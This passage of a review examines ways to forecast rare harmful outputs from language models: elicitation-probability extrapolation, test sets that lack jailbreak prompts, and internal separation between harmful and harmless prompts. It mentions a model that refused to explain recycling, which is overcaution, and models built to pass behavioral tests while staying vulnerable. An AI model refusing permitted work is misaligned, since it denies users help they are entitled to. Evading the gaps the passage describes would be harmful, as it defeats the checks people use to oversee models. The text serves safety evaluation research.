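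An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. The tail forecasts came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were more accurate than forecasts from 100.

The third row of the table covers a risk that the highest elicitation probability doesn't capture. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the harmful sentence, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, although no single query looks risky.

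Looking for one specific sentence misses answers that give the same instructions in another word order. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled many answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term. The highest values again often followed a straight line. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one query would elicit the term more than half the time.

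These results are good evidence that log-probabilities can predict rare failures if a developer looks at the right ones. But they rely on test and deployment queries coming from the same source and on attackers not adapting to the model. The deployments were also at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets, whereas a popular chatbot answers billions of queries.

### When the test set lacks a kind of prompt

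Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the same forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They measured the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They trace such errors to two assumptions. The line has to stay straight all the way to the size of the deployment, and the test set has to contain the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. For the highest deployment score, they split the forecast error into

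$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} \approx T + C - G$$

T is sampling noise, which tends to make forecasts too high with the usual settings. C depends on whether the tail bends, and it can be positive or negative. G is positive when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of prompt that the test set lacks, and zero otherwise.

One of their experiments illustrates the last term. A small Qwen model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts ended in strings that an automated attack had optimized against the model. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attack prompts, while a deployment of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts.

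This may explain why Jones and colleagues had better results. Their queries about each substance all came from one instruction to one model, so they were probably much more alike than real users' prompts. A test set can lack rare kinds of prompts, such as jailbreaks, and new jailbreaks keep appearing. Extreme-value theory extrapolates from patterns already in the data, so it can't account for patterns the data lacks.

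Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make the forecast more accurate. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training only to lower the risk cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both methods made the worst leak about equally improbable, so two models can be similarly safe in the worst case but differ greatly in how well a small test predicts that safety. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. However, the training needs examples of the rare kinds of prompt, so it doesn't remove the problem of attacks that nobody has thought of.

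Any estimate of a rare failure depends on the choice of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from random numbers, keep those that produce the most extreme behavior, vary them and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three rounds and a fifth of the last set reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The method needs only the model's replies, so outsiders can use it. But the estimates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in deployment. They tested for excessively long and repetitive replies but did not test for harmful ones.

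### Separation between safe and harmful prompts

A different indicator is based on the model's internal representations of prompts rather than its answers. In safety-trained models, the vectors for harmful prompts tend to lie apart from those for harmless ones. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the distance between the two groups as an indicator of safety.

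They use the Bhattacharyya distance, which for two distributions p and q over vectors h is

$$D_B = -\ln \int \sqrt{p(h)\,q(h)}\;dh$$

The Bhattacharyya distance between two distributions is zero if they are identical and grows as they overlap less. For two one-dimensional normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation s, it equals (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(8s²), so a distance of 2 means that the centers are four standard deviations apart. Unlike an average margin, it depends on the spread of the distributions.

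Their theory explains why safety training should separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They show that common training losses estimate how much the distribution of preferred answers differs from that of rejected ones. If the preferred answer is a refusal for harmful prompts and a helpful reply for harmless ones, a model can fit the data only by distinguishing the two kinds of prompt. Training on such data produced stronger separation than training on ordinary preference data.

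Haldar, Wang and colleagues report in their conference slides that greater separation was associated with lower attack success. An online summary of *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* says that, across five models, separation had a correlation of −0.82 with the attack success rate (ASR) on SALAD, a broad safety benchmark, and of 0.70 with an overall robustness score.

In a follow-up, *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B in 22 ways and reported the separation and attack success rate (ASR) for each. Some methods used fixed pairs, some used the model's own answers scored by a reward model, and hybrids used both. Before training, the separation was 2.48. The table shows eight of the 22 versions and names the statistical divergence where a method has several variants. The first ASR is for harmful requests altered by the automated attack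 GCG.

| Training | Separation | ASR, GCG | ASR, SALAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs, DPO | 5.77 | 37.2% | 78.9% |
| Fixed pairs, KL | 8.29 | 22.1% | 56.5% |
| Fixed pairs, chi-squared | 17.33 | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Hybrid, reverse KL | 16.65 | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| Hybrid, total variation | 18.04 | 3.4% | 30.0% |
| Own answers, GRPO | 4.62 | 62.2% | 66.5% |
| Own answers, Hellinger | 6.44 | 30.2% | 70.4% |
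| Own answers, chi-squared | 6.31 | 1.5% | 17.0% |

Across all 22 versions, the rank correlation between separation and attack success rate, calculated from the published figures, is −0.86 for GCG and −0.76 for SALAD. These correlations are strong, especially given that every version started from the same model, but they partly reflect differences between the three groups of methods. Within those groups, the correlation for GCG is −0.95 among the nine versions trained on fixed pairs, −0.64 among the six hybrids and −0.54 among the seven trained on their own answers.

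The exceptions are large. The last two versions in the table have almost the same separation, but GCG succeeded 20 times as often against one as against the other. The version with the greatest separation failed on 30% of the SALAD requests. The paper's average robustness score shouldn't count as further evidence, because separation makes up a quarter of it.

Separation has one advantage over a margin on harmful requests, because a model that refuses everything can have wide margins on those requests without distinguishing them from harmless ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO refused to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. Judging by the 7-billion-parameter results, this kind of training also produces little separation.

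However, a distance between two groups can hide rare failures almost as well as an average margin can. When the distance is computed from the groups' means and variances, two groups ten standard deviations apart have a distance of 12.5. If one harmful prompt in 1,000 then moves into the middle of the harmless group, the distance falls only to about 11.9, even though an attacker needs just that one prompt.

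The losses in this work also differ in how they treat rare failures. With r as the implicit reward of a single answer, the KL version minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{preferred}}\,[r] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}\,\big[e^{\,r-1}\big]$$

If 99 rejected answers have a reward of −5 and one has a reward of +5, the average is a reassuring −4.9, but the one bad answer contributes 99.6% of the second term. On fixed pairs, the KL version did better than DPO but worse than most of the alternatives, so emphasizing the worst cases this way wasn't a decisive advantage.

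### Prediction and description

A correlation calculated after testing every model describes those models, but it doesn't show that separation predicts robustness in others. To show that, researchers would have to fix a rule in advance, such as a threshold or a fitted line, and then apply it to models they hadn't used to set it. Neither of the two studies by Haldar's group appears to have done this. The 2026 results extend the pattern to new training methods, but they come from the same group and from Qwen2.5 models, a family the earlier work also included.

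Elicitation probabilities have passed a harder test, in which Jones and colleagues compared forecasts based on them with results from queries outside the test set. The method fits a new line for every model, so it can't predict how an unmeasured model will behave. Schwarzer and Niekum then tried it on other models and another kind of prompt, and its forecasts were consistently wrong in the same direction.

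Angell and colleagues also estimated the risk on 30% of their 7,725 rewrites and used it to accurately forecast the worst cases among the unseen 70%. If they divided the rewrites at random, as their description suggests, nearly every original request had versions in both parts. In that case, the test shows that the forecast works for new wordings of familiar requests, but a deployment also needs it to work for new requests.

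Some evidence suggests that changing the internal separation changes behavior. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* uses the difference between the separation in English and in another language as a training signal, much as Zhao and colleagues used the reward margin. On a Llama and a Qwen model, attack success in low-resource languages fell to near zero. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues found that 23 models often failed to separate opposed moral categories internally, whatever their size or stage of training, and that correcting this improved resistance to attacks. As with wider margins, the training may also have changed other things that matter for safety.

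However, a model can behave safely while remaining vulnerable to changes in its internal states. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues deliberately built such models in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*. A developer would get no warning from such a model's normal replies or from an elicitation probability computed from them.

No study seems to have compared reward margins, elicitation probabilities and internal separation on the same models and attacks. The 22 versions of Qwen2.5-7B would be a convenient place to start, since their separation and attack success rates are already known and computing their margins would require no new attacks.
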